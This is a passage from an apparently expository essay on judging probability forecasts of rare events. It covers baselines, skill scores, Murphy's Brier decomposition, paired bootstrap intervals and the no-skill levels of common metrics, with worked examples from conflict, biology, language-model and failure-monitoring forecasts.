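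Conflict researchers have had trouble beating such references. In the VIEWS data, 87% of country-months have no deaths from armed conflict, and 99% of the monthly figures for grid cells are zero. Entrants in an earlier VIEWS competition predicted the *change* in deaths, and Hegre and colleagues report that a model that always predicted no change beat most entries on common metrics. They attribute this to the tendency of even very sophisticated models to miss outbreaks of war in peaceful places. Yet they also call complex models the best individual tools for predicting changes in fatalities.

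If a model loses to the no-change forecast, its correct warnings therefore did not make up for its errors elsewhere on that metric. The warnings may still be useful, since the no-change forecast never gives any. Scoring only the months in which war broke out would reward anyone who always predicts war. It is safer to select cases by something known beforehand, such as a full year without deaths, and compare warnings with outcomes in those cases.

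For the 2023/24 competition, the organisers asked for whole probability distributions and compared the entries with benchmarks, including Conflictology, which forecasts from historical values. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the challenge, reported that as of February 2025 Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and grid cells. A Markov model, which forecasts from the present state of each conflict and so resembles Murphy's mixture, was close behind at country level. Other entries included transformers and models that used topics from a large collection of news. The forecast window still had months to run, and one year of conflict is not much data, so the order may well have changed. But on the evidence to that point, the additional data and more complex models had not improved on forecasts based on the recent past.

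### The most accurate reference or the same one everywhere

Murphy's rule can make skill scores harder to compare across tasks. If each task has its own best reference, a skill of 0.4 on one task and 0.2 on another may differ only because the second had the stronger reference. An evaluator who wants to compare tasks has good reason to use the same simple reference for all of them.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for forecasts of language model training runs in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's training curve, along with the run's settings, description and code, and predicts the curve at eight later points. Because the 682 runs use different metrics and units, the authors divide each forecast's mean absolute error by the error of repeating the last value, then take the geometric mean of these ratios. Skill is one minus that mean.

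The results depended heavily on the type of curve. On smooth loss curves, Claude Opus 5 had a skill score of 0.65, and the best curve-fitting method that used no knowledge of the experiment scored 0.62. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter 0.13. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored −0.15 on the reward curves, which is worse than forecasting the last value.

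Against the fixed reference, the last value, Claude Opus 5 did better on loss curves than on rewards. Murphy's rule would use the best curve fitter as the reference instead, which reverses the order. Claude's skill becomes roughly 0.08 (1 − 0.35/0.38) on loss curves and 0.34 (1 − 0.57/0.87) on rewards. Both comparisons are legitimate. Skill against the last value shows roughly how predictable each kind of curve is from its beginning, and skill against the curve fitter shows what the language model adds. It is probably best to report a fixed reference when comparing tasks and the strongest simple reference when claiming that a method is worth using. The strongest reference should be chosen by its performance on earlier data, because choosing it on the test set brings back some of the unfairness of an oracle constant.

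The forecaster and the reference should also have the same information. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the full curves of the three most similar past runs, its error on loss curves fell by 39%. A curve-fitting network given the same three runs had a skill of 0.82, against 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the gain seems to have come from the past runs. How closely related these runs can be depends on which ones have finished when the forecast is made. A researcher who launches a whole sweep (a batch of runs that differ in a few chosen settings) at once has no finished runs from it to learn from. This matters because one predictor trained on past runs scored 0.79 when its training data included runs from the same sweep as the test run, and 0.28 when it did not.

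The last value is hardest to beat on curves that seldom move. One such curve is the best result an AI research agent has found so far, which stays flat for long stretches and then jumps. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both forecast gains that never came, so their skill on single agent runs was −0.11 and −0.05, respectively, with intervals that included zero. But when given the early part of every run on a task, the two models could rank tasks by how much improvement was still to come, with rank correlations of about 0.7, compared with 0.54 for the best simpler method. A model that only ties with the last value on individual runs may therefore still make useful forecasts for groups of runs.

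### Simple fitted models

A regression on one or two inputs is a stronger reference than any frequency if the inputs are well chosen. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used such a regression to judge predictions of 484 outcomes in the lives of American families. The inputs came from surveys between a child's birth and age 9, and the outcomes, which ranged from school suspensions to household income, came from age 15. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models and selected the best by cross-validation.

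They scored the winner by $R^2$, the share of squared error it removes relative to the training mean. For a yes/no outcome, this is the Brier skill against the training frequency. The median $R^2$ over all outcomes was 0.03, and for 31% of them the winner did no better than the mean. They then compared each winner with a regression on the one input most strongly related to the outcome. The median gain in $R^2$ over that regression was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median $R^2$ was 0.35, the median gain was 0.06.

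For 31% of the outcomes, the one-input regression beat the winning model, even though the regression was itself one of the candidates. The authors attribute this to the difficulty of choosing among so many models with limited data (2,121 families), since the model that looks best on some families may not be best on the rest. Such a loss is evidence against the whole procedure, including the selection, but it doesn't show that there is nothing for complex models to find. The figures are provisional because the authors have held back half of their families for a final run after peer review.

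Beating a weak regression also proves little. In predicting the youths' height at age 15, machine learning reached an $R^2$ of 0.62, against 0.33 for a regression whose only input was the child's sex. When the authors added the child's height percentile at age 9, the regression also reached 0.62.

Biologists can often do better than an automatic choice of inputs, because they have a theory of what should happen. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models that predict how a cell responds when an experimenter changes the activity of its genes. Five were foundation models, trained beforehand on large collections of single-cell data. The first test used data on 100 genes switched on singly and 124 pairs switched on together. The researchers trained the models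 on all the single genes and half of the pairs, tested them on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits.

One of their references predicted no change from an untreated cell. The other, an *additive* reference, summed the effects of the two genes. If one gene raises a reading by 2 units on a log scale and the other raises it by 1, this reference predicts a rise of 3. It is trained without any data on pairs. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive reference.

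The additive reference is wrong wherever two genes interact. These interactions are a sparse target, and the authors found only 5,035 among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a reading, or 4%. To score the deep models, they flagged an interaction wherever a model's prediction was far enough from the sum of the separate effects, and tried every threshold. None of the models did better than the forecast of no change, which flags every reading where the separate effects add up to a large change. The models missed most *synergistic* interactions, where the pair does more than the sum, because they rarely predicted any and even fewer of those predictions were correct.

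A further test measured how well the models predicted the effects of changing single genes that they had never seen changed. No deep model consistently beat either a simple linear model or a constant forecast equal to the average response over the training genes. Some earlier successes may have come from comparisons with weak baselines. For example, the linear model in the original evaluation of scGPT, one of the foundation models, appears to have predicted that changing any unseen gene would have no effect.

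A linear model trained on similar experiments in another cell type consistently beat everything else, so the target had predictable variation that the deep models missed. With the foundation models' internal descriptions of genes as inputs, the linear model also beat the average response, but it did not consistently beat the version that used descriptions derived from the training data alone.

To be fair to the models, the authors asked the developers to check their code. They also used some true test values in setting up two of the models, which broke the rule about forecast-time information in those models' favour. All four data sets came from cancer cells, which limits how far the result generalises. Other groups found much the same. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, report a simple method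 that outperforms the best deep learning models. In tests on ten data sets using *Systema*, a framework for evaluating such predictions, simple averages performed about as well as established methods. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says "the jury is still out", since newer studies have found metrics on which foundation models do better.

It takes expertise to think of the additive model, and few evaluators have a specialist for every task. A language model can sometimes fill that role. Ellington and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write predictors for 36 tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, with half an hour of running time per attempt, no graphics processor and no pretrained models. On the median task, its baselines closed 95.5% of the gap between the trivial predictor and the published deep-learning model. They matched or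 beat the published model on 12 tasks.

Some of these baselines are hardly simple. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used boosted decision trees and 47 used a neural-network library. Another 23 attempts failed, and counting those as zero lowers the mean from 85.7% to 79.6% but doesn't change the median. In most cases, the task documentation also gave the language model the published score to aim for, though the model had no access to the test labels. The baselines covered less than half of the distance on six tasks, all of them with raw sequences or molecular structures instead of tables of features.

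When a deep model loses to such a baseline, the paper has not shown that its method was needed for that score on that data. The data set may still be valuable, and the model may be useful for something else. The scale starts from a constant, and most methods that use the inputs sensibly will cover much of the early part of it, so the high median doesn't mean that 95.5% of deep learning's contribution is illusory.

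### An existing forecast

The strongest reference is often a forecast that people already use, such as a market price. Tiwari and colleagues tested four open-weight language models that answered from the question alone. They compared them with the market, crowd or statistical forecast for the same question, recalibrated on past outcomes so that the language models would get no credit for fixing a bias that simple recalibration could fix. This reference had a Brier score of 0.0757, and the best language model had 0.0946, a skill of −25%.

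But replacing a forecast and improving it are different aims. If $g$ is the existing forecast, $f$ the language model's and $y$ the outcome, a pooled forecast can move part of the way from one to the other:

$$h = g + \lambda(f-g)$$

The best $\lambda$ reduces the expected Brier score by

$$\frac{\left(E[(f-g)(g-y)]\right)^2}{E[(f-g)^2]}$$

The reduction is positive whenever the disagreement between the forecasts is related to the existing forecast's errors, even if the language model's forecast is much worse.

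Suppose a market gives every case a 10% chance, while the true chance is 5% in half of them and 15% in the other half. A language model forecasts 20% for the first half and 40% for the second. Its Brier score is 0.130 and the market's is 0.090, so it looks useless. But pooling the two forecasts, with a weight of 0.1 on the language model, lowers the score to 0.0895. If someone used past outcomes to recalibrate the model's forecasts from 20% to 5% and from 40% to 15%, it would score 0.0875 on its own and beat the market.

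On the real questions, a pool whose weights depended on the source of the existing forecast scored 0.0732, a 3.35% improvement over the reference (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). On 1,173 later questions that had been set aside, the gain was similar in size but its interval included zero. The benefit was clear on Manifold, a smaller prediction market, and close to zero on Polymarket. The pool generally gave language models less weight on questions where more people had traded or forecast. This fits the idea that a large crowd has already used most of what a language model knows, though the number of participants is not a measure of accuracy.

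A predictor that does worse than an existing forecast therefore shouldn't replace it, but might still be useful as a second opinion. To find out, the evaluator has to collect the predictor's forecasts before showing the predictor the existing one. When Tiwari and colleagues showed the language models the external forecast first, the measured value of combining the two forecasts fell by about half.

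## Computing a skill score and its uncertainty when events are few

A forecaster with real information can have negative skill, as Finley's tornado forecasts showed. The skill score alone can't be used to distinguish such a forecaster from one with no information. In 1973, Murphy found a way to distinguish them by splitting the Brier score into a part that comes from badly chosen probabilities, a part that comes from telling cases apart, and a part that depends only on the target.

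### Murphy's decomposition

A forecaster gives the probability $f_k$ to $n_k$ of the $N$ cases in a test set, and a share $o_k$ of those cases turn out to be events. If the base rate in the test set is $\bar o$, her Brier score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k-o_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k-\bar o)^2 \;+\; \bar o(1-\bar o)$$

These terms are, in order, the calibration error, the resolution and the uncertainty. *Calibration error* is zero if events happen exactly as often as she says they will. Meteorologists call it reliability, which can be confusing because lower values are better. *Resolution* measures how far the event rates in her groups of cases lie from the base rate, and higher resolution lowers her score. *Uncertainty* is the same for every forecaster and equals the score of a constant forecast at the observed base rate.

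That constant therefore beats her exactly when her calibration error exceeds her resolution. Her skill against it is

$$\frac{\text{resolution} - \text{calibration error}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the terms are differences between scores. Recalibrating a forecast means replacing each stated probability with the frequency of events when the forecaster stated it. Calibration error is the original forecast's score minus the recalibrated forecast's score, and resolution is the constant forecast's score minus the recalibrated forecast's score. The same subtraction works for log loss because it doesn't depend on squared errors.

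The decomposition also works with a stronger reference than a constant. Siegert applied it to forecasts of 27 European summers, using a score for whole probability distributions. The resolution was 0.079 kelvin against the long-run climate, but only 0.043 kelvin against a forecast based on the previous summer.

### Negative skill with a good ranking

Suppose 100 of 10,000 test runs of an AI system end in a rare failure. A monitoring model assigns 200 of the runs a 90% chance of failure and the rest a 1% chance.

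| Forecast | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 9,800 | 20 | 0.2% |

The model catches 80% of the failures, and the runs it flags are almost 200 times as likely to fail as the others. Its Brier score is

$$\frac{80 \times 0.1^2 + 120 \times 0.9^2 + 20 \times 0.99^2 + 9780 \times 0.01^2}{10000} = 0.01186$$

A constant forecast of 1% scores 0.0099, so the model's skill is −0.20. The decomposition shows where the loss comes from.

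| | Brier score | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.00506 | 0.0197 |
| Resolution | 0.00310 | 0.0282 |
| Uncertainty (the constant's score) | 0.00990 | 0.0560 |
| Model's score | 0.01186 | 0.0475 |
| Model's skill | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| Score after recalibration | 0.00680 | 0.0278 |
| Skill after recalibration | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Nearly all of the calibration error comes from the 200 flagged runs, where the model predicts 90% and the true rate is 40%. Replacing 0.9 with 0.4 and 0.01 with 0.002 raises the Brier skill to 0.31. This greatly helps anyone who multiplies the probability by the cost of a failure, but it doesn't help someone who only wants a list of runs to inspect, because the ranking stays the same.

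The original model does worse than the constant forecast under the Brier score but better under log loss. Relative to the constant forecast, each of the 120 false alarms adds about 0.81 to the total Brier score and each of the 80 hits reduces it by about 0.97, so the false alarms outweigh the hits. Under log loss, each false alarm adds 2.3 nats and each hit removes 4.5, so the hits outweigh the false alarms. Log loss is not generally more lenient toward overconfidence, since the model's log-loss skill would have been −0.33 if it had forecast 99% instead of 90%.

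Conversely, a forecast can be well calibrated but carry little information. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) compared three forecasts of a stock-index loss so large that it should occur on only 1% of days. One forecast, based on the worst 1% of the previous 250 trading days, was the only one to pass a standard calibration test, but its skill against a constant forecast was 0.08. A model that used trading data from within each day failed the test but had a skill of 0.28. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules based on calibration may therefore reject the best forecasts and accept ones that react slowly to a crisis.

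### Recalibration on held-out data

The skill of 0.31 is slightly too high because the 0.4 and 0.002 were calculated from the test outcomes themselves. This hardly matters for a model that outputs only two probabilities. But if a model gives every run a different probability, each probability occurs once, and the frequency of failure after it is either 0 or 1. Recalibrating to these frequencies would make any such model's forecasts perfect, even if its original probabilities were random.

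The remedy is to learn the new probabilities on one part of the data and score them on another. Suppose each half of the 10,000 runs has 100 flagged runs. In the first half, 35 flagged runs and 12 others fail, and in the second, 45 flagged runs and 8 others fail. An evaluator who learns the failure rates and the constant baseline on each half and tests them on the other gets a skill of 0.23 on the first half and 0.36 on the second. Pooling the two gives 0.30, slightly below 0.31.

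When a model gives many different probabilities, the evaluator needs to group or smooth them, most simply by sorting them into a few bins. *Isotonic regression* fits the best set of probabilities that never decreases as the original forecast rises, but Dimitriadis and Puke consider it prone to overfitting. Overfitting is a particular danger when events are few. If the run with the highest forecast fails, isotonic regression gives 100% to every later run with a forecast at least as high, and the log loss becomes infinite if any of them does not fail. Dimitriadis and Puke prefer to fit a straight line. For a rare yes/no event, a line can give probabilities below zero, so a logistic regression with two parameters is probably safer.

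Forecast probabilities can be too far from 0 and 1 as well as too close. Żatuchin (2026), in *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, predicted which brands a language model would name when buyers asked for recommendations. The forecasts came from earlier answers to the same questions, with so much smoothing that a brand named in all three earlier answers got a probability of at most about 0.9. Most brands appeared either always or never, and these brands accounted for about three quarters of the squared error. Żatuchin then chose a rule with much lighter smoothing and tested it on newly collected answers, where its Brier score was 0.0259, compared with 0.0587 for the old rule. Part of this gain may come from the three additional answers per question that the new rule could use.

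Evaluators should report skill both before and after recalibration on held-out data. The first figure shows whether people can use the probabilities without adjustment, and the second shows how well the model separates likelier cases from less likely ones. A model whose skill rises from −0.20 to 0.30 needs a simple correction, but one whose skill rises only to zero probably adds nothing to the base rate.

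### Correlation and skill

Some evaluators report the correlation between forecasts and outcomes instead of a skill score. In 1988 Murphy showed how the two are related. If $r$ is the correlation, $s_f$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the forecasts and outcomes, and $\bar f$ and $\bar y$ are their means, the squared-error skill against the mean outcome is

$$r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_f}{s_y}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar f - \bar y}{s_y}\right)^2$$

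The terms after $r^2$ penalize forecasts that vary by the wrong amount and forecasts that are too high or too low on average. Correlation does not reflect either error, since multiplying every forecast by ten or adding 0.3 to each leaves it unchanged.

For the monitoring model, $r$ is 0.56 and the formula gives 0.3135 − 0.4793 − 0.0320, or −0.198. The larger penalty arises because the forecasts vary too much, and the smaller one because their mean of 2.8% is nearly three times the base rate. After recalibration both penalties are practically zero and the skill is $r^2$. A squared correlation is thus the skill a forecast would have after the best possible correction of its scale and offset. Anyone who reports only correlations assumes that this correction is easy to make.

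### Objections to skill scores

A skill score can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs even when the underlying score is proper. Gneiting and Raftery say that skill scores are generally improper, and that the Brier skill score is proper only in the limit of many independent forecasts, as Murphy showed in 1973. Suppose a forecaster knows that 100 test runs contain either one failure or three, with equal probability, but cannot tell which runs will fail. She believes that each run has a 2% chance of failing, and forecasting 2% for each run gives her the best expected Brier score.

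But if her reward is her skill against the observed base rate, the evaluator divides her error by 0.0099 when there is one failure and by 0.0291 when there are three. The same error counts about three times as much in the sample with one failure, so she should move her forecast towards that sample's failure rate. Her expected skill rises from −0.0068 if she forecasts 2% to −0.0051 if she forecasts 1.5%.

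Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, note that the problem disappears if the base rate $p$ comes from other data and the reference score is fixed at $p(1-p)$. If the evaluator takes the rate from training data but scores that constant on the test runs, as most do, the problem remains because the denominator still depends on how many failures occur. With a training constant of 1%, the forecaster above would again do best by saying about 1.5%. The simplest solution is to train or pay forecasters according to the raw score and use the skill score only for reporting. The incentive to misstate the forecast is small anyway once a test contains many events.

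Jolliffe and Stephenson also discuss Mason's 2004 objection to using a constant forecast at the base rate as the baseline. Other uninformed forecasts have negative skill against it, so a forecaster with a little real information can score near zero and look unimpressive. An *equitable* score would give every constant forecast the same expected value, but they prove that no score that averages over individual cases can be both equitable and proper. They would keep the score proper and suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best uninformed forecast.

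Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that the formula compares forecasters with a perfection that nobody can reach. If 40% and 0.2% are the true chances of failure given everything that anyone could know before a run, then 0.31 is the highest possible skill, and a reader who takes it to mean "31% of the way" will underrate the model. Wheatcroft would prefer to divide by the improvement that the best possible probability forecast would make, but concedes that its score is never available in practice. (It may sometimes be possible to get close. An evaluator who can repeat the same test run hundreds of times can estimate its chance of failure directly.)

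Wheatcroft prefers to report the plain difference between two scores, which for log loss has a clear meaning. The recalibrated monitoring model improves on the constant by 0.028 nats per run, so it assigns about 2.9% more probability to the actual outcome, as a geometric average. This is a good reason to report the difference as well, but a ratio is still needed when targets have different base rates. As Mason (2008) points out, low Brier scores are easy to get when events are very rare, so a score of 0.009 is mildly good if the base rate is 1% and terrible if it is 0.1%.

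The ratio is also biased in small samples. Wheatcroft gives an example with two equally good forecasters whose errors are independent and normally distributed. The expected squared-error skill of one against the other should be zero, but it is $-2/(N-2)$, which is −0.25 for 10 forecasts and −0.02 for 100. This bias always favours the reference.

When events are rare, the reference score may be close to zero, and a single case can then change the skill score greatly. Suppose that failures happen once in 10,000 runs, and a model forecasts 0.01% every time except for one false alarm at 90%. If a test of 10,000 runs contains one failure, which the model misses, its Brier skill against a constant 0.01% is −0.81. If the test contains no failures, its skill is about −8,100. The difference between the model's Brier score and the reference's is 0.000081 in both tests. When several small tests have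 to be combined, adding up the model's scores and the reference's scores before computing a single skill is therefore better than averaging the skills.

Error in the estimated reference rate is a smaller worry and rarely matters. Estimating the rate from $n$ training cases raises the constant's expected Brier score by a fraction $1/n$, or 0.1% for 1,000 cases. With 1,000 cases and a 1% base rate, expected log loss rises by about 1%, provided that the training data contain at least one event. Some evaluators avoid this error by taking the rate from the test data, as *GenCast* (2023) does for a machine-learning weather model, which makes the constant an oracle constant.

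### Intervals from paired differences

Most of the uncertainty in a skill score comes from the small number of events in the test set. An evaluator can easily overstate it by putting a separate interval around each forecaster's score. Suppose a weak model forecasts a 1.8% chance of failure for half of the 10,000 runs and 0.2% for the other half, and both rates are correct. Its Brier score has a 95% interval of 0.0079 to 0.0117, and the constant forecast's is 0.0080 to 0.0118, so the two look indistinguishable. But both scores depend mainly on how many failures happen to occur, which affects them almost equally. If the evaluator instead takes the difference between the scores on each run, the model is better by 0.000064 on average, with an interval of 0.000033 to 0.000095, so its advantage is small but distinguishable from zero. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the same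 reason for comparing forecasters question by question.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the model, any recalibration and the reference before looking at the test outcomes.
2. For each case, subtract the reference's score from the model's.
3. Draw cases at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the test set, and average their differences. If cases come in related groups, draw whole groups.
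4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

This is a *paired bootstrap*. The usual formula (the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) gives nearly the same interval when the cases are independent and there are a fair number of events.

With its probabilities of 0.4 and 0.002 fixed in advance, the recalibrated monitoring model has a Brier score 0.00310 lower than the constant's (interval 0.00197 to 0.00424). Dividing the difference and its interval by the constant's score of 0.0099 gives a skill of 0.31 (interval 0.20 to 0.43). Recalculating the ratio in every resample gives a narrower interval, roughly 0.24 to 0.38, because the two scores rise and fall together. The original model's skill is −0.20 (interval −0.44 to 0.05). Even 10,000 runs are not quite enough to show that its probabilities are worse than a constant,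 because it differs from the constant on only 200 of them.

### Counting events instead of cases

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, explain why events matter so much. When two forecasters each give a fixed probability, the difference between their scores on any one case can take only two values, $\Delta_1$ if the event happens and $\Delta_0$ if it doesn't. The average difference over $N$ independent cases then has the variance

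$$\frac{p(1-p)(\Delta_1-\Delta_0)^2}{N}$$

where $p$ is the true probability. The only random quantity in the comparison is the number of events. If one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 0.2% for each of 10,000 cases, the first has the better log loss if there are 14 events or fewer, and the second if there are 15 or more. Even if 0.1% is exactly right, there is about an 8% chance of 15 or more events, so the worse forecaster would win about one test in twelve. Serafini and colleagues recommend using an interval for the difference and stating no preference when it includes zero.

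The table shows results for the recalibrated monitoring model in tests of different sizes. In each test, it flags 80% of the failures, and 40% of the flagged runs fail.

| Runs | Failures | Brier skill | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.31 | −0.05 to 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.31 | 0.20 to 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.20 to 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.28 to 0.35 |

Adding 900 failures to the test of 10,000 runs would make the skill score's interval about a third as wide, while adding 90,000 safe runs would not narrow it. *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* (Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino, 2008) found that establishing skill for infrequent events takes a few hundred forecasts. At a base rate of 1%, that many forecasts would include only a handful of events, which is unlikely to be enough. It is better to plan a test by the number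 of events it should contain.

### Related cases

Even the number of events exaggerates the amount of evidence if the events are related. The 10,000 runs might be 1,000 prompts with ten runs each. If all ten runs of a prompt always turn out the same way, the test really contains 1,000 cases and 10 failures, and the table's first interval, which includes zero, is the correct one. More often the runs of a prompt are only partly alike. If the score differences within groups of $m$ cases have a correlation $\rho$, the interval is wider than for independent cases by a factor of about

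$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

which is 1.7 for ten runs and a correlation of 0.2.

Resampling whole groups deals with this without requiring an estimate of $\rho$. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), language models made five forecasts for every question, and the bootstrap resampled questions, keeping each question's five forecasts together. Training with the Brier score as a reward lowered the Brier score by 0.0213, with a 95% interval of 0.0118 to 0.0314. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends resampling the largest units that are independent of each other. For example, pages from one document belong together, and all the documents from one supplier may too.

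Outcomes sometimes fall into very few independent groups. Żatuchin scored 648 yes/no outcomes in each round, but they came from nine families of questions, translated and repeated. Forecasts from a question's own history beat forecasts from the brand's average by 0.0532, and resampling the families gave an interval of 0.0249 to 0.0858. Żatuchin warns that an interval from so few groups is only approximate.

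Days in a sequence have no natural groups, but neighbouring days are often alike. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) compares two warning systems whose scores differed on only 32 of 731 days, and finds a correlation of 0.34 between the score differences on successive days. One of its methods is to resample blocks of 27 consecutive days, which are much longer than the period over which the weather stays correlated but much shorter than the whole record. The resulting uncertainty interval is still rough because it depends on those 32 days, some of which belong to the same spell of weather.

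If a test contains no events, the bootstrap gives a false impression of precision, because every resample also contains none. Such a test provides almost no information about skill, but it does give an upper bound on the event rate. For $n$ independent cases, the rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, or 0.03% after 10,000 runs without a failure.

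## What a forecast without information scores on accuracy, F1 and ranking metrics

Many evaluations report accuracy, F1 or the area under a curve without a skill score, so readers have to know for themselves what a forecaster with no information would have scored. This *no-skill level* differs between metrics, and for some it changes with the base rate.

### No-skill levels

Suppose a forecaster with no information says "yes" to a fraction $\theta$ of cases chosen at random, as a Dutch Draw classifier does. On average, her precision equals the base rate $p$, and her recall (called the *hit rate* in forecasting) and *false alarm rate* (the share of non-events she labels "yes") both equal $\theta$.

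The no-skill level of accuracy, as shown earlier, is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the hit rate and the share of non-events labelled "no". For her it is $(\theta + 1 - \theta)/2$, or 0.5, whatever she does. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which in her case is

$$\frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2p\theta}{p+\theta}$$

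This rises with $\theta$, so she does best by saying "yes" every time, which scores $2p/(1+p)$.

Ranking metrics need a probability or other number for each case instead of a label. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the evaluator lowers the threshold for a "yes". For a forecast without information, the two rates are equal at every threshold, so the curve is a diagonal with an area of 0.5 beneath it. The same forecast has a precision of $p$ at every threshold, so the area under its precision-recall curve is $p$.

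| Metric | No-skill level | At a 1% base rate | In Finley's data | Finley's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Larger of $p$ and $1-p$ | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.966 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.761 |
| F1 | $2p/(1+p)$ | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.371 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.761 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | $p$ | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.162 |

Finley beats the no-skill level on everything except accuracy. (His ROC area equals his balanced accuracy because he gave only two kinds of forecast.)

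An F1 score means little without its no-skill level, which is the score from forecasting "yes" every time. A score of 0.30 is 15 times that level when the base rate is 1%, but falls below it when the base rate is 30%, where the no-skill level is 0.46. Ebert and Milne consider this a significant weakness, because the same score can be better than chance in one case and worse in another. Forecasting "no" every time is a useless reference for F1 because it scores zero by convention.

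The area under the precision-recall curve is usually estimated by average precision, and when events are few, a random ranking's expected average precision is higher than the base rate $p$. In a test of 1,000 cases with 10 events, it is 0.016, compared with a base rate of 0.010. With one event it is 0.0075, more than seven times the base rate. Ties can cause a much larger error. If the software starts the curve at a precision of 1 and joins the points with straight lines, a constant forecast gets an area of $(1+p)/2$, or about 0.5 for a rare event. Scoring a constant forecast first, as Hamill and Juras suggest, would reveal this error.

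### Scores that correct for chance

Some scores subtract the result expected by chance, so their no-skill level is always zero. Three of them date from the dispute over Finley's forecasts, and chance again means placing the same number of "yes" labels at random.

| Score | Definition | Finley |
|---|---|---|
| Peirce | Hit rate − false alarm rate | 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52 |
| Heidke | (Correct − correct by chance) / (all cases − correct by chance) | 0.36 (the skill against random forecasts calculated earlier) |
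| Gilbert | (Hits − hits by chance) / (hits + misses + false alarms − hits by chance) | (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.22 |

Both "never" and "always" score zero on all three. Gilbert's score is also known as the equitable threat score, but Hogan, Ferro and colleagues argue in *Equitability Revisited* that it is not equitable, because random forecasts all have the same expected score only in the limit of a very large sample.

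Stephenson, Casati and Wilson (2004) point out in *Verification of Rare Extreme Events* that the Gilbert score equals H / (2 − H), where H is the Heidke score. The two scores therefore always rank forecasters in the same order, so reporting both adds nothing. The Peirce score can give a different order. Ebert and Milne compare two forecasters who each make six errors and are right 98.8% of the time. One has five false alarms and one miss, and the other has one false alarm and five misses. Their Heidke scores are both 0.619, but their Peirce scores are 0.823 and 0.498.

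The difference arises because each miss lowers the Peirce score by one over the number of events, while each false alarm lowers it by one over the number of non-events. In Finley's data, a miss therefore lowers the score by 2,752/51, or about 54, times as much as a false alarm. A forecaster who wants a high Peirce score should say "yes" whenever the chance of an event is above the base rate, whereas one who wants high accuracy should do so only when the chance is above one half. If the base rate is 0.1%, a 0.2% chance is enough to justify a "yes" under the Peirce score.

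The choice of score affects decisions in avalanche forecasting. One method finds the past days most similar to today and gives a warning if at least $k$ of them had avalanches. Ebert and Milne reanalysed a 2004 study of this method. The Peirce score was highest at $k=2$ on Swiss data and $k=3$ on Scottish data, while the Heidke score was highest at $k=3$ and $k=5$ respectively. Accuracy on the Swiss data was highest with no warnings, because at most 30% of the warnings were right at any $k$.

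Ebert and Milne conclude that the Peirce score is the only adequate score for rare and severe events, partly because it penalises misses more heavily. They also argue that a forecaster's task is to fit the forecasts to the weather, so a score should treat the number of actual events as fixed, which the Heidke score does not consistently do. JWGFVR, however, suggests that the Peirce score may be more useful for frequent events, because for rare events it depends almost entirely on the hit rate.

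The objection seems right if the score is meant to guide decisions. The Peirce score's penalty for a miss depends on how rare the event is, not on how much harm it does, and an avalanche does just as much damage where avalanches are common. Ebert and Milne themselves say the weighting would become a drawback for events that are both severe and very common. The Peirce score still works well at any base rate as a test of whether forecasts contain information.

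### Why the scores shrink as events become rarer

Stephenson and colleagues examined about six years of rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, the Peirce, Heidke and Gilbert scores all fell towards zero. Accuracy rose towards 1, and would have done so for almost any forecaster. The hit rate fell roughly as a power of the base rate:

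$$H = hp^k$$

A random forecaster who gives as many warnings as there are events has a hit rate of $p$, so $k$ is 1. With a smaller $k$, the hit rate falls more slowly as events become rarer. The table uses $h=1$ and $k=1/4$, which is roughly how the Eskdalemuir forecasts behaved. It also assumes equal numbers of warnings and events, which makes the Peirce and Heidke scores identical.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Hits relative to chance | Peirce and Heidke | Gilbert | Extremal dependence index |
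|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 5.6 times | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
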